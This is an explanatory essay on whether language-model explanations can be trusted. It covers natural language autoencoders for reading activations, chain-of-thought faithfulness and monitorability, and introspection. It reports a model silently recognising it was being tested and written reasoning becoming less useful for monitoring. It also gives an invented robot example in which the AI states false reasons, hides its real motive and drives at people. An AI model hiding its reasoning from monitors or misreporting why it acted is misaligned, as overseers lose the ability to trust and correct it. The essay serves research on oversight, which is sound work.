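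*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's activations into text by training two copies of the model together. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A description that leaves out a lot gives a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative ones. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, and in principle the two copies could develop a code that misleads human readers. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a situation as a test without saying so in its output. Such findings are credible because the researchers checked them with other methods.

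These descriptions are local because they explain the model's activity at one moment, whereas a decision tree for the whole policy is global. A local description may be more useful to someone investigating an accident, but it is of little use to an auditor who needs to know what the model would do in every situation.

A fuller explanation may be more achievable than these changes of direction suggest. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% were. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and extends it to very large language models. Even if the hypothesis is right, researchers would still have to show how the neurons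 combine to produce a particular tool call.

### Explanations in the model's own words

People can also read the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts, or ask it afterwards why it acted. These are different kinds of evidence because the earlier reasoning is part of the input when the model chooses its action and can affect the choice, while an explanation written afterwards cannot.

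A language model's written reasoning is not always the source of its answer. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) varied whether prompts showed the final answer to a problem. The models' performance depended mostly on whether the prompt included the answer, and much less on the reasoning steps. They could write coherent reasoning towards a given answer but were poor at deducing an answer from the reasoning alone. The paper concludes that such reasoning may often be justification after the fact, though it relies mainly on one set of text problems.

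*Thought Anchors* seems to contradict this, because changing a sentence often changed the answer. The results probably differ because Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model found difficult and did not supply the answers. A model may depend on its written reasoning when it has to work out the answer, but it has little need for that reasoning when it can see the answer. Even when the model does depend on it, a sentence can influence the answer without giving the real reason for it. For example, "Wait, let me check that" may change everything that follows without revealing what prompted the check.

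Recent comparisons suggest that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither comparison measures what share of explanations are false. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that written reasoning might be a fragile source of evidence, while recommending that developers use it alongside other methods.

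*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, presents evidence that language models have some ability to introspect on their internal states. A model's explanation of its own decision could therefore be based on more than guesswork, but the reader can't tell from the wording when it is.

Suppose the robot's language model explains why it turned back: "The battery was low. Checking the distance to the charger settled it. I always put people's safety before a delivery." The explanation sounds complete because it moves from a feature to a decisive moment to a general policy. Each sentence needs a different test:

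| Claim | Level | Test | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery was low | Feature | Change the battery reading | The robot still turns back |
| Checking the distance settled it | State | Replace that step and let the model continue | It turns back just as often |
| It always puts safety first | Model | Count its choices over many runs | It drives at people when a delivery is late |

Given these results, all three claims are false. The real reason might be an instruction to return by five o'clock, which the explanation doesn't mention. The model could still write that explanation, because its training text contains many examples of how a careful person would justify turning back. The summaries that language models write about other agents carry the same risk.

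A true claim at one level doesn't support the others either. Even if the battery test had succeeded, the robot might still drive at people when it was late. Someone who has to act on such an explanation should therefore separate its claims and test the one their decision depends on. A supervisor might check the battery reading, while a safety officer would have to count how often the robot drives at people in its way.
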